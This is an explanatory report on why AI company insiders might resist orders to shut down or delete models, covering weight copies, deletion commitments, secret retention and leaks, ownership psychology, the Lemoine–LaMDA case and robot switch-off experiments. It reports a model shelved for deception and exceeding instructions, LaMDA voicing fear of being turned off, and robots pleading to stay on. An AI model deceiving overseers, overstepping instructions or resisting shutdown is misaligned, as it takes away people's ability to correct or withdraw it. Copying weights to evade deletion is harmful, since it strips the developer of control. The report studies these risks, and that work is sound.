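# Insiders who resist deleting or shutting down the AI systems they built

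## What does it take to shut down or delete an AI model?

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers. A company's computers adjust these numbers during training and then use them to produce text, code or other output. Shutting a model down means no longer running it, while deleting it means destroying every copy of the numbers so that nobody can run it again. A developer may want to shut down or delete a model because it is unsafe, because its training broke the law, or because it is old and expensive to keep running. Plans for handling dangerous AI often assume that the developer can withdraw it.

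The people who carry out such a decision are insiders, meaning employees, contractors and partners with authorised access to the system. Some may have spent years building it. They might refuse the order, delay it, publish the model or secretly keep a copy. They might do so out of attachment to their work, a belief that the system can suffer, a conviction that science should be open, or worry about money and career. How far they can resist depends first on what they are ordered to stop.

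### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could respond to AI-related threats, cites the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues on why weights are valuable. Weights embody everything costly that went into training: the computing power, the collected and processed data, and the improvements in method. Whoever obtains them can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training cost. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, goes further and treats possession of the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. The first paper's more cautious wording seems right, since a copy is of little use to someone without the hardware and skill to run it. But a copy can be stored until hardware gets cheaper,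 which may be enough for someone who wants to save a model from destruction.

A developer holds many copies and versions of a model's weights, so *Certified Safe* is misleading about deletion when it describes the weights as sitting in "what amounts to a single computer file". The description is fair about size, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. They then train further from a checkpoint to make several versions of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that while Anthropic was training its Claude Mythos Preview model, "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards existed alongside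 the standard one. There are also backups, copies on the servers that answer users' requests, copies in a cloud partner's data centre, and whatever researchers have put in their own working folders. Whoever orders the deletion of "the model" has to list all of these, or somebody has to decide which of them count.

Shutting down a model is easier than deleting it. Operators can cut off access or take the model off the servers, and they can restore it just as easily. Deleting a stored model requires someone to find every copy and erase it or make it unreadable. Until then, the model is inactive and costs little to keep. The company can neither shut down nor delete a copy held elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues stress that unauthorised copying of the weights takes a model entirely out of its developer's control, and that the new holder can train away its safety measures. The developer may not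 even know that the copy exists.

### From withholding to deletion

The mildest thing a developer can do with a worrying model is not to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch was due in October, and users would have had access to the model in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI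 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

When a developer cancels a model's launch, the weights remain unless somebody separately orders their destruction, and staff may go on using them. Companies commonly run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release; OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Delaney and colleagues think that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. A company's researchers could then depend most on a model that the public never sees, which would make that model harder to give up.

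A developer can also restrict access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic's staff had gotten access at least six weeks earlier. Milder restrictions leave the model open to everyone but block some kinds of answers.

Retiring a model ends all access to it, though sometimes only temporarily. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a warm conversational style, and brought it back after paying customers asked for it. The company then retired it in 2026, though some business customers kept it until 3 April, according to *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. OpenAI could reverse the first withdrawal because it still had the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases publicly.

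In a rollback, the developer replaces the current model with an older or weaker one. The service continues, so customers lose less than if the developer withdrew the model without replacing it, and the developer can restore the newer model after fixing the problem.

Deletion is the only one of these steps that nobody can undo, provided every copy is deleted. The developer could train a replacement by the same methods, at about the same cost, but would not get the same weights.

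### The clause that foresaw deletion

Anthropic once committed in advance to deleting a model under certain conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and earlier versions tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of required safeguards. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, required the right safeguards even for storing a model. If a model needed the stricter set, called ASL-3, and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used only for that purpose. If those measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would switch to a less capable model where protection against misuse by customers was too weak, and would "delete model weights" where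 protection against theft was too weak.

This split is sound because taking a model off the market does not stop a thief from stealing the stored file, so a company that cannot guard the file has to delete it. Anthropic added that it should rarely need such restrictions, given the interim measures available.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer contains the commitment to delete weights. The company justifies the rewrite by arguing that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version also required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now promises delays only in certain situations,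 such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it states on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

That freedom presumably extends to deletion, but the change matters for anyone inside the company who might object. An engineer who resists a decision that two executives made last week can argue, with some justification, that it was still open to debate, whereas resisting a deletion announced long before means breaking a known rule.

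### Who gives the order and who carries it out

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on most questions of deployment and development. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members. Regulators have also made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, and a court in a copyright case may order the destruction of infringing copies.

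The actual deletion falls to engineers with credentials for the storage systems, researchers who have their own copies, and the cloud companies that host the servers. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertook to guard against employees who had no access to the systems that process weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had standing access or could request it for a limited time. Engineers need that access to delete a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks it was considering, chiefly that an unguarded model would help large numbers of people make weapons. That may well be right about weapons, but a deletion order fails if even one engineer keeps a copy.

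AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets its developers correct it or shut it down without resistance. Even if a model is corrigible, somebody must still notice that something is wrong, decide to act, and get the decision carried out on every machine that holds a copy. A model stored on a disk is not running, so its corrigibility does not affect whether an engineer copies its weights. If the engineer later runs the copy, a model that accepts correction from whoever operates it may be as compliant with the engineer as it was with the company. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving models and malicious employees as separate threats, and either could lead to an unauthorised copy.

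### Open, passive and secret resistance

Staff can openly oppose a shutdown by arguing against it in meetings, signing a petition, declining to run the command themselves or resigning. Management then knows about the opposition and can usually give the task to somebody else, so open resistance saves a model only if it changes the decision or if too few qualified people remain to carry it out.

An engineer can passively resist an order to delete a model by delaying the work or interpreting the order narrowly. They might put the job at the bottom of the queue, ask for one more review, or take "delete the model" to cover the weights in current use but not the earlier checkpoints, specialised versions or backups. A manager will find this hard to tell apart from ordinary care. An engineer who asks for written confirmation of exactly what to destroy may be doing the job properly, because erasing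 the wrong data is a serious mistake and a company in a lawsuit may have a legal duty to preserve evidence.

Secret resistance includes secret retention and leaks. In secret retention, an insider keeps a copy of the model after being told to destroy it and lets the people in charge believe that the order was carried out. In a leak, an insider secretly releases the weights outside the organisation without permission. People soon discover a leak to the public, even if they don't identify the leaker, and nobody can undo it. A retained copy may stay on one person's drive for years without anyone running it, and that person can still hand it over or destroy it.

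People also use "leak" for the release of confidential information, which is different from saving a system. If an employee gives a journalist a model's alarming test results, the company can still delete the model. An employee who takes the weights home preserves the system without informing anyone. Publishing the weights does both, but the usual case for whistleblowing supports only the disclosure, because the public may have a strong interest in learning what a company knew about a model even if it has no interest in the model's survival. Disclosure can even help get a model deleted, as when an employee reports that managers have kept one they had promised to destroy.

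There is little public evidence of how often insiders or outsiders have taken AI models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some thefts may have been suspected but not confirmed, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Copies that insiders keep are even harder to detect, because those people already had access and did not need to break in. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that openly visible cases were rare up to that date, but very weak evidence about copies that somebody kept and never mentioned.

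## Does building something make people unwilling to give it up?

Engineers' contracts usually give their company ownership of the AI models they build. But people can feel that something is theirs even when they don't legally own it, which psychologists call psychological ownership. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define it as a state in which a person feels that something, or a piece of it, is "mine". They argue that employees can come to feel this way about their jobs, their ideas and the products they work on. They also cite the psychologist William James, who observed in 1890 that people feel as if they themselves are annihilated when something they have made is suddenly swept away.

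*The State of Psychological Ownership*, by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, traces the feeling of ownership to the wish to have an effect on the world, to express who one is and to have a place of one's own. *When does construction enhance product value?*, by Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, summarises the theory as holding that the feeling grows when people control a thing, know it closely and put something of themselves into it. AI engineers may do all of this when they choose the settings of a training run, learn over months where the model fails, and give up evenings to fix it. The theory therefore predicts that some of them will become attached to the model, but not how strong the attachment will be or whether it would lead them to disobey an order.

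### What builders will pay

The best-known experiments on this question are in *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). In one, some students assembled a plain black IKEA storage box while others only inspected a finished one. All 52 then bid for the box with their own money. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box, a procedure that gives people a reason to bid what the box is worth to them. The builders bid 78 cents on average, 63 per cent more than the 48 cents the others bid for an identical box.

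In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for the same crumpled objects and 27 cents for origami by experts. Norton and colleagues also asked 14 more students, who had folded their own cranes, what a typical student would bid for them. Their guesses averaged 21 cents, and their own bids 19 cents, so they apparently believed that the cranes were good. An engineer who argues against deleting a model may likewise sincerely think it is exceptionally valuable and not notice that having built it affects the judgement.

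Norton and colleagues then tested whether effort still makes people value a product more when they take it apart or leave it unfinished. They paired 118 students, gave them small Lego sets, and had them bid on their own set and their partner's. Students who had built their set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had built a set and then taken it apart bid 43 and 29 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who received a ready-made set bid 32 and 26 cents. In the last experiment, 39 students worked on storage boxes, but the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. These students bid 59 cents on average, compared with $1.46 for those who had finished, although they could easily have completed the box at home. Norton and colleagues conclude that effort makes people value a product more only if the effort succeeds.

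If this carries over to AI, people would be less attached to a model when a company stops its training halfway than when it deletes the finished model. The Lego result is harder to apply because Norton and colleagues measured how much people valued the sets after taking them apart, not whether they minded doing so. Participants also had no reason to refuse. The low bids suggest that attachment fades once the thing is gone. That may comfort people at a company after they delete a model, but it doesn't make it easier for them to order the deletion.

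### How well the effect holds up

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) replicated the basic finding in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* and concluded that psychological ownership helps to produce it. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood had children stick together foam monsters. Five- and six-year-olds rated the monster they had built above an identical one, but three- and four-year-olds did not. The amount of effort made no difference to the older children's preference, and feelings of ownership alone could not explain it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children start to value their creations once they have a developed idea of themselves, because the creations then reflect on them.

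The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments implied. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies and found that people who had put work into a product valued it about 0.57 standard deviations more than people who had not. The estimate fell to 0.38 after a correction for weak results going unpublished. Among digital products, the effect was 0.63 before any such correction when people had customised the product, but weak enough that it may not exist when they had only assembled it. Developers make thousands of choices about an AI model, so the figure for customised products seems more relevant to them.

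Walasek and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for applying this research to employees, who usually don't own what they build. In their first experiment, 168 volunteers either assembled a small science kit, assembled a different one, watched a video of the assembly or did something unrelated. They learned only afterwards whether the kit in front of them was theirs to keep. Among owners, those who had built the kit valued it at least 56 per cent more than any other group did. Among non-owners, building it made no clear difference. A second experiment, with Lego, found no significant effect on price for anyone, but a third, with wooden butterflies, showed the same pattern as the first.

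The non-owners in these experiments are in roughly the same position as an AI company's staff, who build something that belongs to somebody else. But the builders in Norton and colleagues' experiments did not own their boxes either, and they still bid more. The Lego experiment by Walasek and colleagues suggests a possible middle position, because people who had built the set felt more strongly that it was theirs, whether or not they owned it. An employee may feel that a model is "mine" without being willing to pay much for it, let alone risk a job or prosecution.

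### Employees who take their work with them

In 2002, CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began collecting cases of crime by insiders. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 cases from this collection in which insiders took confidential information such as software, business plans or customer lists. In 21 cases, an "ambitious leader" organised the theft for some larger purpose, usually by recruiting other employees. In the other 27, an "entitled independent" acted mainly alone and took the material to a new job or a side business.

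These 27 people most resemble an engineer who keeps a private copy of a model. Three-quarters took material from their own area of work, and ten (37 per cent) had helped to develop what they took. Moore and colleagues put more weight on a figure of 60 per cent, which also counts people who had signed an intellectual property agreement with their employer. This seems a poor measure of attachment, because someone who signed had reason to know that the material belonged to the company but may not have made any of it.

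Even the ten are weaker evidence than they look. Among the ambitious-leader cases, 62 per cent of the insiders had helped to develop what they stole, a much higher share than among the entitled independents. Moore and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that entitled independents were more likely to have done so. On their own figures, having helped to build something does not distinguish the people who felt entitled to it from those who joined a scheme in the hope of a reward.

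The study also found that 37 per cent of the entitled independents, not necessarily the same people, took the material with no particular plan, just in case they ever needed it. This is the closest example in the study to secret retention. Money alone does not easily explain why another man broke into his former employer's office after losing his job. He wanted to know whether the company had made any progress on the product he had helped to develop.

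Moore and colleagues describe how contribution and entitlement may reinforce each other in employees who steal from their companies. New employees want to contribute and put time into a product. Once their contribution is visible, those inclined to feel entitled start to regard the group's product as partly their own. They invest more in it, which strengthens the feeling, especially if they think their own part was crucial. Ordinary praise can strengthen it further. One of the researchers met an employee at serious risk of stealing whose superiors had told him that he had saved the company "millions of dollars".

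In this account, entitlement leads to theft after a disappointment. The company refuses a pay rise or a promotion, the employee looks for another job, and when he gets an offer he takes "his" work with him. A third of the entitled independents had shown dissatisfaction, and about half stole within a month of resigning. Fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer about the theft, which suggests that many saw nothing wrong with it. The account is plausible, but it is a hypothesis that Moore and colleagues built from court records, press reports and some interviews, and they acknowledge that entitlement is difficult to measure from such material. They also think the loop depends on personality, so most people who contribute just as much would never enter it.

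The study cannot show how many of a company's engineers would take a copy. Moore and colleagues selected cases that had ended in prosecution in the United States and had left enough records, and they warn against generalising from them. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many employees had built something valuable and left without it, and how many had taken it without getting caught. In the study, 37 per cent of the thieves had helped to develop the material, but this does not mean that 37 per cent of developers steal. If 37 per cent of all staff with access had helped to develop it, the figure would show no connection between building and stealing.

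The sample probably also leaves out people who never used what they took. Some companies discovered a theft only because the thief tried to use the material, as when a man demonstrated a slightly altered version of his old employer's program at a trade show and his former colleagues saw it. An engineer who copies a model but never runs it would not be caught this way. The study also doesn't cover people who copy something because it is about to disappear, since the employers in its cases intended to keep the software and customer lists that were taken.

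### Carrying on after an order to stop

Research on disobedient inventors comes closer to that situation. *Stealing Fire*, a 2010 theoretical paper by Mainemelis, defines "creative deviance" as violating a manager's order to stop working on a new idea. He argues that companies cause it by encouraging employees to come up with ideas, and often giving them time and freedom to explore, when they lack the resources to develop every idea. By the time a manager tells an employee to stop, the employee has become attached to the idea, and the attachment grows with the time and effort already spent. Leading AI companies probably fit this description well, since their researchers have many more ideas than they have computing power to try.

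Mainemelis's best example is Charles House, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard who was developing a large electrostatic display screen. After a market study put worldwide demand at no more than 50 displays, House was ordered to stop, but he kept working. David Packard, one of the company's founders, later ordered him to abort the project, and House disobeyed again. Hewlett-Packard eventually shipped 17,769 of the displays and used the technology in more than half of its instruments.

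The company then gave House a "Medal of Defiance". Its text praises him for defying the market studies and promoting his invention by "pen, tongue, and airplane", but omits that he had disobeyed two orders. Mainemelis thinks this omission is typical and useful to the company, which can celebrate the result while keeping the rule that employees must obey. Colleagues who knew the whole story could conclude instead that disobedience is fine if you turn out to be right.

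We know about House because the display sold. Engineers who defied an order and wasted a year's budget are not celebrated, so a collection of famous cases makes disobedience look wiser than it is. Mainemelis expects defiant projects to fail more often than approved ones, but to produce something radical when they succeed.

House's case is also a weaker precedent for secretly keeping a model. He needed equipment, money and allies, and he campaigned openly for his display, so his superiors had chances to stop him. An engineer can keep a model just by copying a file. The order to House also rested on a sales forecast, which customers could prove wrong by buying the product. If a company deletes a model because it might help somebody build a weapon, an engineer who saves it has no similar way to show that the company was mistaken. Years without a disaster would not rule out a later one, and other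 people would suffer if it happened.

Such an engineer may still have generous motives. Shukla and Kark (2020), in *Now You Do It, Now You Don't*, argue that people who want to help others may ignore a manager because they feel more committed to the people they hope to help. Their example is Daniel Gold, an Israeli brigadier general who pushed ahead with the Iron Dome missile-defence system in 2005 without full authorisation. Gold said his incentive was saving lives. Israel's State Comptroller criticised his methods, and Gold won the Israel Defense Prize in 2012. A researcher who believes a model could speed up the search for a cure could reason as Gold did, and attachment to the work would make the argument more convincing to them.

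Managers' reactions probably affect whether people disobey again. Mainemelis predicts that swift, severe and certain punishment reduces creative deviance, while a company that punishes some cases, ignores others and rewards a few will sustain some of it. Many companies may want that, because they sometimes profit from disobedience like House's. The evidence so far is thin. Shukla and Kark cite earlier research in which leaders' responses, such as punishing, rewarding or forgiving, led to different long-term results, including further disobedience in some cases.

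*In direct breach of managerial edicts*, a small interview study, supports part of the prediction. The researchers interviewed four managers and ten employees whose colleagues had named them as exceptionally creative, at a software company and a media company in south-west England, about defying orders. The practices that encouraged defiance included inconsistent reactions from managers, a heavy emphasis on costs and little tolerance for dissenting views. The sample is too small to show how common defiance is, and the researchers sought out the most creative employees. Still, the finding suggests that if managers at an AI company have long overlooked unauthorised experiments because some of them succeeded, staff may expect the same leniency when they are told to delete a model.

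The same study lists other responses besides defiance. An employee may drop the idea and keep proposing new ones, propose fewer from then on, or leave and pursue the idea elsewhere. Leaving is lawful and often sensible, but many of the thieves in the CERT study took their copies when they left.

### When past effort becomes a reason to continue

People sometimes put more into a failing project because of the money and effort they have already put in and cannot recover, known as sunk costs. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. As Moore and colleagues describe it, people stop citing the original reason for the project and cite the size of the investment instead. A 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, which Pelled recounts, shows one possible source of this behaviour. Women went through an initiation before joining a discussion group, and those whose initiation was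 more embarrassing rated the same dull discussion more highly, apparently because they preferred to think that joining had been worth the embarrassment.

Moore and colleagues use the idea to explain why people who have spent months planning a theft seldom back out, though they admit they cannot be sure it played a part in their cases. In one case, a woman looking for a job met someone online who pretended to own a competing business. She hesitated to send him her employer's confidential information, then sent a little, and then found it harder and harder to stop. Passive resistance to a deletion might develop in the same way. An engineer who has asked for one delay and defended it to colleagues may feel committed to asking for another.

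Organisations also escalate their commitment to projects. Mainemelis points out that a manager can easily turn down an idea when somebody first suggests it, but that stopping it gets harder once it is a formal project with the company's commitment behind it. Executives who approved an expensive training run may be as reluctant to lose the model as the engineers who carried it out, so they may never order its deletion.

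Some people who want to keep a model have a better reason than sunk costs, however. The money spent on training is gone whether or not they delete the model, but the weights would cost a great deal to replace. That replacement cost is a good reason to keep the model if it outweighs the danger of doing so. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the engineer would be just as keen to keep an identical model that another company had trained and handed over for free. If not, the work already done is probably influencing the decision.

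Escalation can be compatible with Norton and colleagues' finding that people place little value on a box they have not finished. The bids measured what the unfinished box was worth to its builders, and a person may place little value on a half-trained model as it stands but still badly want to finish it. A company that halts a training run early may therefore find that nobody minds deleting the checkpoints but several people want to start the run again.

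### From storage boxes to AI models

None of these researchers studied people who train AI models, and several features of that work may weaken attachment, most obviously the size of the teams. Norton and colleagues mention Linux, an operating system that volunteers built through many small contributions, and suggest that each contributor may like the result less when the work is shared this way. Hundreds of people may work on a leading AI model. Someone who cleaned part of the training data or sped up one calculation has less reason to think of the whole model as their own, although a team can also develop a shared sense of ownership.

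Spreading attachment to a model across more people hardly lowers the risk of a failed deletion if all of them can copy the weights, because a single kept copy is enough for the deletion to fail. Suppose that ten engineers have access and each has a 10 per cent chance of keeping a copy. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If a hundred engineers have access and the larger team cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The individual percentages are invented for illustration and probably far too high. A company can reduce the risk much more reliably by giving fewer people access.

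If attachment grows with time and effort, as Mainemelis argues, staff also have little time to become attached to a model that will be obsolete within months. OpenAI, for example, planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The successor also uses much of the same code, data and methods, so engineers can take pride in the new model and regard the old one as a draft. House could not do this, because abandoning the display would have meant abandoning the whole idea.

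This consolation depends on why the company deletes the model. When a better version has replaced it, most of its builders will probably feel little more than nostalgia, unless they regard it as a companion or a possible mind. But if the company decides that a whole line of research is too dangerous and orders staff to destroy the models, data and code, there is no successor to be proud of. Attachment would be strongest in this case, where deletion matters most for safety, because the people who developed the method would lose what they had worked for and have to accept that it had been a mistake.

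Attachment will also vary within a company. A researcher who has worked more or less alone to build a specialised version of a model controls it, knows its quirks and has put months of effort into it, much like the people with the storage boxes and unlike most of the large team behind the main model. The only copy may be in that researcher's working folder, where people carrying out a deletion order can easily miss it.

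## What do people do for a system they think can suffer?

People may want to save an AI system they did not build if they believe it can suffer. The best-documented believer inside an AI company is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded that LaMDA, the company's then-unreleased chatbot system, was a person. He told Futurism in 2023 that he had never been on the team that built LaMDA, although he had shown them how to add his algorithm for reducing bias. Attachment to his own work therefore explains little of what he did.

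### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 as part of his job. He had signed up to test whether the system used discriminatory or hateful language, Tiku reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), the Washington Post article that made the case public. When he asked about religion, the chatbot talked about its own rights and personhood, and he pressed further. Lemoine was an ordained Christian priest. He told Tiku that he had decided as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

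In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google's top executives a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), about whether the system has feelings and experiences of its own. Most of it is an "interview" that he and a collaborator put together from nine conversations on two days in March. They cut the material for length, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but did not rewrite LaMDA's answers. When Lemoine asked what LaMDA was afraid of, it answered that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off" and that this would be exactly like death. He also promised LaMDA that he would do everything he could to make sure others treated it well.

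Two senior managers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into the claim and rejected it, but Lemoine carried on. The Deccan Herald reported that he wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it. He also introduced LaMDA to a lawyer. Lodewick recounts in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022) that Lemoine said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had merely invited one to his house, where the chatbot hired him. Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings. Google denied this. By Lemoine's account, the lawyer later backed off because he worried about losing his licence.

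Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical activities. On 5 June he gave a US senator's office documents that he said were evidence that Google and its technology discriminated on religious grounds. The documents concerned the company's treatment of people, so handing them over was closer to ordinary whistleblowing than to an attempt to protect LaMDA.

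The next day Google put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he sent a message headed "LaMDA is sentient" to a mailing list of 200 people, asking them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence, but nobody replied. He went public with the Post article and the transcript on 11 June, after his leave began, although Lodewick gives the opposite order. In a tweet that SFist (2022) reproduced, he wrote that Google might call publishing the transcript sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing a discussion with a coworker.

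Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, as Kantrowitz reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). The company told CNN (2022) that it had reviewed his claims extensively and found them "wholly unfounded". It said it dismissed him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies, including the duty to safeguard product information. Google also said it had worked for many months to clarify the matter with him (The National, 2022). Lemoine argued in his defence that people have a right to shape technology that may significantly affect their lives, and that perhaps Google should not be making all the choices.

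None of these reports mentions an attempt to copy LaMDA, and Google did not publicly accuse him of one. He advocated for the system and publicised its words, and he may not have been able to do more. He told LaMDA he could look into its programming, but according to the memo, he talked to it through an internal demonstration page that hid which model was answering. The memo names a colleague who could find out. More importantly, there is no sign that Google planned to delete LaMDA at the time. His case shows that an employee will break confidentiality rules and lose a job over such a belief, but not what he would have done if told to erase the weights.

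He was later leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for about 30 years, even though he still thought such systems could suffer and feel joy. He told Futurism that society had not settled enough questions about human rights to add non-human beings to them. He also said that Google had been about to release a chatbot in autumn 2022 but deleted it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. It is unclear whether he meant that Google erased a model or only cancelled a product. He cited the decision as a sign of Google's caution and did not complain about it.

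### Robots that ask to stay on

Lemoine had talked with LaMDA for months before he read its statements about being turned off. Psychologists have tested how people respond to a similar plea from a machine they have just encountered.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), 49 people played Mastermind, a code-guessing game, with a small talking robot called the iCat, which could move its face. The robot gave some players clever suggestions and others stupid ones, and it was either polite or pushy. Everyone was told beforehand, in written instructions, that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever, which makes the task more like deleting a model than closing a program. After eight minutes, the experimenter told the players over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed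 as they turned the dial.

Every player switched the robot off, taking an average of 34.5 seconds when it was clever and polite and 11.8 seconds when it was stupid and pushy. Because of problems with the software and the procedure, Bartneck and colleagues had usable data from only 38 people, in groups of eight or eleven, and they urged great care in interpreting the results. The times for the clever, polite robot also varied so much that a few very slow players could account for much of the difference.

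*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that gave people more room to refuse. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that they should not, saying it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

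Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with one of 42 when it stayed silent. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Some also gave reasons such as having had a free choice or being afraid of doing something wrong. Among those who switched the robot off, the objection raised the average delay from 4.7 to 10 seconds.

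A friendly manner mattered less than Horstmann and colleagues had expected. People liked the joking robot more and felt more stress after choosing whether to switch it off, but they were not clearly more likely to leave it on. They hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly pleaded to stay on. Horstmann and colleagues think people needed time to make sense of the outburst, so some of the hesitation may reflect confusion rather than pity.

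The plea mainly slowed down people who were enthusiastic about technology or had few negative feelings about robots. *It was Tragic* (2025) cites a later study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes to robots complied more often with a robot's request to stay on. AI engineers presumably tend to be enthusiastic about technology, so familiarity with machines may not protect them from such pleas. But engineers know much better than students how a system comes to produce a plea, and neither experiment tested whether that knowledge makes a difference.

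Every player switched off the iCat, while nearly a third of people spared the pleading Nao, perhaps because Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch the robot off and Horstmann and colleagues told them that they could. Horstmann and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which people received orders. In one, all the participants gave a robot what was supposed to be the highest electric shock, though they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion. In the other, all of them smashed a small robot with a hammer. The comparison is loose because the robots and participants differed, but people seem far more willing to spare a machine when nobody in charge has told them not to. A deletion order from a company's chief executive is much more like the instruction in the iCat experiment than the choice in the Nao experiment.

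Hesitation of this kind shows that a plea can affect behaviour even when it comes from an obvious machine, but not that people believed the machine could suffer. It also provides very little evidence about secret retention. A student could spare Nao by doing nothing, without penalty, but an engineer who wants to keep a model has to copy it, hide the copy and lie to colleagues, at the risk of dismissal or prosecution. The experiments are more relevant to passive resistance.

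A deletion also differs from these scenes because stored weights cannot plead, and the engineer who erases them sees file names on a screen. Any emotional pressure has to come from earlier conversations, which may have lasted for months instead of ten minutes. The eight experts surveyed in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) disagreed about how far emotional bonds could lead laboratory staff to copy a model.

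### How many researchers think AI could have experiences?

Lemoine was an outlier in 2022. Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and come to a different conclusion from his. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

Many of them nevertheless think that some future system could have experiences. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 838 members of the US public. The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist at 1 per cent by 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that such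 a system would never exist was 10 per cent among researchers and 25 per cent among the public.

We can't infer from these answers how many people at an AI company would think its current model can suffer. A system might have experiences without any of them being painful. The survey covered researchers in general, most of whom have no access to a leading company's weights, and they gave their forecasts before the newest models existed. A median also doesn't show how many people hold extreme views, and those people matter most here because one person with access can keep a copy.

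The figures suggest that the belief will become more common among staff, since 2034 is not far off. Even Agüera y Arcas, who rejected Lemoine's claim, wrote in the *Economist* that talking to LaMDA had made him feel "the ground shift under my feet". In 2023 an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether he worried about beliefs like Lemoine's spreading. Pichai said he expected to see more of them as models became more capable, as Mollman reported in *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world,' says fired Google engineer* (2023).

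### Users who protest and mourn

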